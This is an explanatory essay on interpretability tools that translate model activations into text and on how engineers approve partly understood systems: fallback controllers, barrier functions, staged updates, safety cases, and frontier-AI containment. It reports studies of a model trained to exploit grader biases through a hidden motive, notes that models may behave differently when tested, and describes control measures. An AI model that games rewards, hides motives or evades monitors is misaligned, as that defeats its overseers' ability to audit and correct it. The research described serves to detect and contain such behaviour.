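Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into such components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so outsiders learn less from reading what the models do write. The company also needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems. Tools that translate activations into text now support some monitoring of Anthropic's deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

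### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the main tool of this kind. The tool consists of two networks made from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The trained tools score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

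The descriptions have led to at least one correct prediction. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions well before the reply began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

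A more systematic test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of the system grading it. This motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

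That is a clear improvement, but a clean audit would still be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has one, and an audit finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability only from 50% to 46%. Ten clean audits would lower it to about 16% if each one's chance of missing the motive were independent of the others, but it might well not be. Tools trained on a later layer of the same model produced no mention of the grading system, so repeating the audit with one of those tools might miss the motive every time.

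### Predicting what a change in the prompt will do

For assurance, the most direct test of such a tool is whether it helps to predict behaviour on a different input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which several techniques based on activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

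Bazzani and Mossing ran a related experiment on the open model Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the right answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A tool described the model's activation at the square, and a second AI model judged from that description whether the square had influenced the answer. The second model's scores improved early in the tool's training and then stopped rising, and none of the researchers' attempts to improve the tool made a clear difference.

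They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. An activation is a record of one run, like a voltage reading from a radio. The mechanism in the four-number network came from the weights, which determine every run. Text descriptions of activations can therefore help investigate an incident even if they don't support predictions about untested cases.

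The tool did better at revealing information already present in the activations. Qwen3-8B usually identified a book's period or an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. But some abilities declined with longer training. The descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving.

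### Can a description be useful and wrong?

That decline fits an objection Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Training rewards text that lets the second network recover an activation, even if the text is false. For example, if a passage is about a Korean dynasty, a description that wrongly mentions one of its kings still helps identify the right activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions from a similar tool were enough to pick out the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But simple statistical classifiers working directly on the activations were better at sorting them into categories.

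An earlier study of related tools, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), found that descriptions may often reflect the describing model's knowledge of the world more than the target model's. A description can therefore sound well informed while revealing little about the target.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their tool often makes false claims. They trust general themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words, and check important findings by other methods. They also tested whether the tool's descriptions relate to what causes the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the edit back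 into a change of activation and applied it to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In a similar experiment with a rhyming poem, the edit worked only about half the time.

Changing how the tool is trained can reduce its false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained it to represent all the activations that would fit a description instead of predicting just one. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true statements and a penalty for false ones. Accuracy rose when they did this briefly at the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they did it throughout. Such rewards also depend on claims that someone can check against the text, and there are no known answers against which to check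 claims about a model's unstated reasons.

### After further training

An explanation may also stop being true when developers retrain the model. This is easy to check for the four-number network because the proof programs accept any set of weights. An engineer could rerun the shortest programs after every update, which would take a few million operations. If the network still worked the same way, the proved accuracy would stay about the same. A sharp fall would show that the explanation no longer fitted, even if the network still gave the right answers.

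No such program exists for a chatbot. In the test with the hidden motive, the researchers built the description tool from the altered model, as they would when auditing a commercial model. Repeating this for each new version requires training two more copies of a large language model, and the tool then generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. Anthropic considers that too much computation for every word of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

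## Approving systems whose behaviour is only partly understood

Engineers and regulators often have to decide whether to approve a system before anyone has a complete theory of it. They can still have good grounds for relying on it if they surround the part they do not understand with parts they do, so that safety no longer depends on predicting how the first part will behave.

### A simple controller in reserve

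If a neural network drives a truck on a private mine road and nobody can prove that it will brake for every obstacle, engineers can add a second controller that only brakes and a small program that switches control between the two. Computer scientists developed this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a version in which only the second controller and the switching program need certification in advance.

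The switching program has to act well before a collision. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely from that point. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

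The stopping distance determines the boundary of the truck's recoverable states, and is *v*²/(2*b*) for a speed *v* and a constant braking rate *b*. If the brakes take 0.4 seconds to act, the truck travels another 0.4*v* before it starts to slow.

| Speed (metres per second) | Gap needed on a dry road (*b* = 5) | Gap needed on packed snow (*b* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 m | 29 m |
| 20 | 48 m | 108 m |
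| 30 | 102 m | 237 m |

The program must also allow for the time until its next check. Under one rule, described in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the program works out what would happen if the complex controller kept control for one more interval and the simple one then took over. Suppose the program checks every 0.1 seconds and the truck can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. If the truck is travelling at 20 metres per second, it could cover 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check, and would then need 49.3 metres to stop. On a dry road the simple controller must therefore take over once the gap falls to about 51.3 metres.

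The neural network does not appear in this calculation. As Hobbs and her co-authors point out, a more complex main controller does not make the safety proof harder, and engineers can change that controller without repeating the proof. The proof relies instead on a theory of the truck, the brakes and the road, and the guarantee holds only if that theory is correct. For example, if the program is written for a dry road but the road is covered with snow, the simple controller takes over with 51.3 metres left and the truck hits the obstacle at about 15 metres per second.

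The same design can protect people from their own failures. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system, introduced on the jets less than two years earlier, then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers needed a good model of the aircraft and the terrain, but they didn't need a theory of how pilots behave.

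### Barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other. With a barrier function, the system instead changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires.

For the truck, leave out the brake delay and let *d* be the gap to the obstacle. The barrier function is the spare distance,

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

which is zero when full braking would stop the truck just in time. The filter requires that *h*′ ≥ −*αh*, where the dash again means a rate of change and *α* is a positive number the designer chooses. The spare distance may then shrink, but only in proportion to what is left, so it never falls below zero. As with a Lyapunov function, the engineer follows one quantity instead of calculating every possible path.

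The gap shrinks at the rate *v*, and an acceleration *a* changes the stopping distance at the rate *va*/*b*. Substituting these into the requirement gives a limit on the acceleration:

*a* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

For a truck at 20 metres per second on a dry road, with *α* = 0.5 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Gap | Spare distance | Highest permitted acceleration (metres per second squared) |
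|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 (full braking) |

If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 when the gap is 100 metres, the filter passes the command on unchanged. If the gap is 60 metres, the filter replaces the command with braking at 2.5. Doubling *α* would let the truck hold its speed until the gap was 60 metres, but the truck would then have to brake harder.

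According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the set of states that a barrier *h* certifies must exclude every failure and can be no larger than the set from which the system can stay safe. The gap alone would not work as *h* for the truck, because braking changes the gap only by changing the truck's speed. By the time the gap is small, there may be no braking command strong enough to keep the truck safe.

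Finding a valid barrier is hard when the brakes or motors have limits. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, study a car with more grip under the wheels on one side than on the other. Braking as hard as possible on both sides stops the car soonest, but the uneven forces can spin it. Braking with equal force on both sides prevents the spin but lengthens the stop. Their controller lets the car turn and slide within set limits, and continually predicts whether a backup controller could keep it within those limits with the friction available. The controller has worked in simulation, but it assumes that the driver's steering angle changes slowly, and a driver who feels the car turn may well jerk the wheel.

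### Where a monitor does not help

A monitor needs a safe fallback. A truck on an empty road can stop, but an aeroplane cannot, so its fallback may be to circle in clear air. A spacecraft's may be to enter a safe orbit. Stopping can be dangerous for a vehicle in the fast lane of a motorway or a surgical robot halfway through a cut.

Engineers may also be unable to prove that the fallback works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system is running. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The checks still require a theory of how the aircraft fly, but not one of the fallback controller's design.

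Some dangers cannot be stated as a limit, such as the danger that a child behind a parked van is about to run out. Even a rule that can be stated, such as "keep 48 metres from the obstacle", works only if the truck's systems locate the obstacle correctly. If the monitor gets that location from the same learned vision system as the main controller, one mistake can defeat both. The original Simplex design protected only against faults in the complex controller.

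Where there is no precise limit, engineers can try to predict when a learned controller is about to perform badly. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that steered a small satellite in orbit. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. A separate statistical model, fitted to simulations, used the network's internal activations to predict whether it would meet both requirements.

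In flight, the predicted performance began to fall after about 900 seconds. At about 1,250 seconds the satellite stopped meeting the target requirement, because it had correctly turned away from the Sun. Nearly six minutes' warning is useful, but this was one scenario and it resembled the simulations, so it does not show how well the warning would work in unfamiliar conditions, where operators would need it most.

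A monitor also adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in. Someone has to verify it too. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues advise against using a monitor if a simple controller can do the whole job or engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

### From 97% to one error in a billion

In 2025 the National Academies compared the 97.0% accuracy (a 3% error rate) of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ commonly expected of a safety-critical system. They concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone could not close this gap.

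The first figure is measured per photograph, while in aviation the second is measured in catastrophic failures per flight hour. The 97% comes from a 2019 paper and appears to count an answer as correct if any of the classifier's five best guesses is right. Many of the classifier's errors would also be harmless, such as confusing two breeds of dog.

The gap still looks at least as large when both rates are given per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate means 1,080 errors an hour. To have no more than one disaster in a billion hours, the rest of the system would have to stop all but about one in a trillion of those errors from causing a disaster.

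The National Academies therefore want engineers to design systems that stay safe when the learned part is wrong. They suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, for cases where the camera fails. If six different sensors each missed 3% of obstacles, and their failures were independent, all six would miss the same obstacle less than once in a billion times. But heavy fog impairs both cameras and lidar, and the software that combines the sensors can fail too. Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates, just as they cannot for separately written programs.

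Another suggestion is for the system to slow down when the classifier reports low confidence. This helps only if its high-confidence answers are more reliable. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that they are wrong at most once in a million would take three million randomly sampled high-confidence answers without an error.

### Freezing a system or approving its changes

Regulators can also limit how much a system changes after they approve it. The simplest rule is to freeze the system, so that the version in service is the one engineers tested.

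The FAA's AI roadmap calls systems frozen in this way "learned AI", as opposed to "learning AI". Neither kind has an established approval process for the most critical roles yet, since the agency was still recommending new standards in June 2026.

Hobbs and colleagues expect the restrictions on neural controllers in spacecraft to loosen gradually. For now, developers train the controllers on the ground and keep them fixed after launch. Next, they may continue training on the ground and send periodic updates. Training on the spacecraft might follow if computers and algorithms improve, and safety would then depend heavily on monitors. The steps for verifying a system that learns on board do not yet exist.

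Learning in use can also invalidate an argument that a regulator has accepted. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) recommends revising that argument between missions, at fixed points where people can review it. For example, an aircraft could collect data in flight but change its behaviour only after engineers had examined the new version on the ground.

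In December 2022 Congress allowed America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it later. Under the agency's final guidance of December 2024, the maker describes the changes it plans, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks of the changes. It can then make changes that follow the plan without applying again. A maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might get approval to retrain it for new scanner models, but not to start diagnosing tumours with it.

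Such a plan depends on the quality of its tests. Suppose it permits an update if the new version finds the bleeding in every one of 60 fresh scans. A version that misses 5% of cases has a 4.6% chance of passing. If the maker tries 20 such versions, there is a 61% chance that at least one will pass. A good plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make the test harder with each one.

The plan also assumes that the maker controls the changes, but a company that builds a product on another firm's language model may not. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the company cannot rely on keeping the version it assessed.

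### One safety case, from claim to evidence

No single measure is enough, so engineers combine several. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the performance of "black box" components is unknown in untested scenarios. Requirements for autonomous systems are also often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. The guidebook, which is advisory, covers run-time monitors, formal verification, deliberate attacks on the system, and testing that continues after the military has accepted the system.

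It also recommends assurance cases. For the truck at the mine, the main claim might be that in dry weather it will hit a stationary obstacle less than once in a million hours. That claim depends on several smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What connects the evidence to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking from any recoverable state stops the truck in time | The stopping-distance formula | A proof, given the theory of braking |
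| On this road the brakes always slow the truck at 5 metres per second squared or more | Brake tests with various loads and speeds | A theory of tyres, friction and wear, to cover untested cases |
| The switching program follows its rule | A computer-checked proof of its code | The meaning of the programming language, and a correct specification |
| The sensors report every obstacle in time | 3,000 trials without a miss | The theory of random sampling |
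| The truck runs only in dry weather, with the equipment that engineers tested | Operating rules and maintenance records | Trust in people and procedures |

The neural network does not appear in the table. It may be an excellent driver, but the case does not rely on that.

Setting out the argument also shows where it is weakest. Suppose the truck meets an obstacle about once in 100 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 trials without a miss put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the sensors' failure rate. The evidence therefore supports a claim of at most one collision in 100,000 hours, which is ten times weaker than required. The operator could run 30,000 trials, add a different kind of sensor, or accept the weaker claim.

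Waiting for 3,000 obstacles to appear naturally would take 300,000 hours, so the testers would have to place them on the road themselves. The result then depends on how well the obstacles they choose match those that really end up on the road. A reviewer might ask whether they had tried a loose cable or a sheet of dark plastic.

The doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%.

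Some engineers want parts of the case to be calculated while the system is running. Asaadi and her co-authors did this for a simulated aircraft that used a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line while taxiing. A probabilistic model combined the network's estimates, the images and a check for unusual images. It continually updated the probability that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the line, so the system could respond when that probability fell too low. This probability depends on a theory as well, because the researchers fitted the model to simulations. It can be trusted on a real runway only to the extent that the simulations resemble one.

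### Safety cases for frontier AI

Lee and colleagues explain why this kind of argument is harder to make for the most capable AI models. Like aviation certification, a traditional safety case assumes predictable behaviour and hazards that engineers can list in advance. Developers discover many of a large AI model's abilities only after training it. They also often have no agreed right answer to compare its outputs with, so they may argue only that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces.

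Proofs about the models themselves cannot currently provide the assurance that testing lacks. The National Academies judged it infeasible to scale existing verification methods enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for such models.

OpenAI has nevertheless started to use safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

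Part of OpenAI's approach resembles the design of the truck. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These safeguards concern computers and networks, which engineers understand much better than they understand the model. But unlike the distance the truck covers before its brakes act, the harm a model could do in 35 seconds can't be calculated with a formula, so that part of the case has to rely on judgement and on attempts to break the containment.

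### Drugs and human drivers

All this may seem too demanding, since society approves many things without a full theory of how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew its main mechanism until 1971. A driving examiner with no theory of the learner's brain watches them drive for perhaps half an hour, then lets them drive alone for decades. If these approvals are reasonable, requiring more of software seems unfair.

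The comparison with drugs and drivers shows that regulators can approve a system before anyone can explain how it works inside. But those regulators have other knowledge that helps them predict untested cases, and only part of it applies to software.

People share a biology, so a drug that 3,000 volunteers tolerate will probably suit most similar patients. People also mostly perceive the world in the same way, so a learner driver who stops for a cyclist in sunshine will very likely recognise one in drizzle, as other people do. Driving examiners rarely state this theory, but more than a century of driving supports it.

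Copies of a program are even more alike than people, so testing one copy tests them all. But we still lack a reason to expect success in one situation to carry over to another. The simulated autopilots, for example, failed easier cases after passing harder ones.

Drug companies also start small, giving a new drug to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, then often to thousands. Software developers can release updates in stages too, which works well for common faults. Suppose an update causes one crash in 10,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive two hours a day, it would cause about 20 crashes on the first day. If the company first released it to 1,000 cars for two weeks, there would be a 94% chance of at least one crash, so the company would probably discover the fault before the other 99,000 cars received the update.

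The same trial would usually miss a rare fault. If the update caused one crash in a million hours, the trial would have a 97% chance of recording none, and the full fleet would then have about one crash every five days. Drug trials have this weakness too. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, that shows only that it affects no more than about one in 1,000 people. Regulators accept this partly because they keep collecting reports after approval and can withdraw the drug.

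Those later reports are useful because the drug stays the same. An aspirin tablet sold today has the same active ingredient as one from 1899. Most drivers' abilities also change slowly, but a software company can replace its product overnight, so past reports may describe a version that is no longer in use. Regulators can largely solve this problem by freezing the software or controlling its updates, but not for a system that is useful mainly because it keeps learning.

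Drivers also risk their own safety, money and licence, and drug makers can face lawsuits. Liability gives a software company a similar reason to be careful, but it does not provide evidence of how the software will behave in untested situations. Liability is also a weaker incentive when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, or when nobody can establish which of several systems caused it.

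A fleet of cars running the same system accumulates driving experience much faster than any person could, as Waymo's driverless miles show, and a correction can reach every car at once. But a fault also reaches every car at once, whereas 100,000 human drivers do not all develop the same blind spot at the same time.

The comparison with drugs and drivers is therefore fairest for software that stays fixed, works in familiar conditions and can fail occasionally without disaster. It is a much weaker argument for approving a flight controller that must not fail more than once in a billion hours, because no drug or driver has to meet that standard. It is also of little help with an AI model that may behave differently when it detects a test. Many drivers also take more care with an examiner in the car, but examiners know roughly how people drive afterwards.
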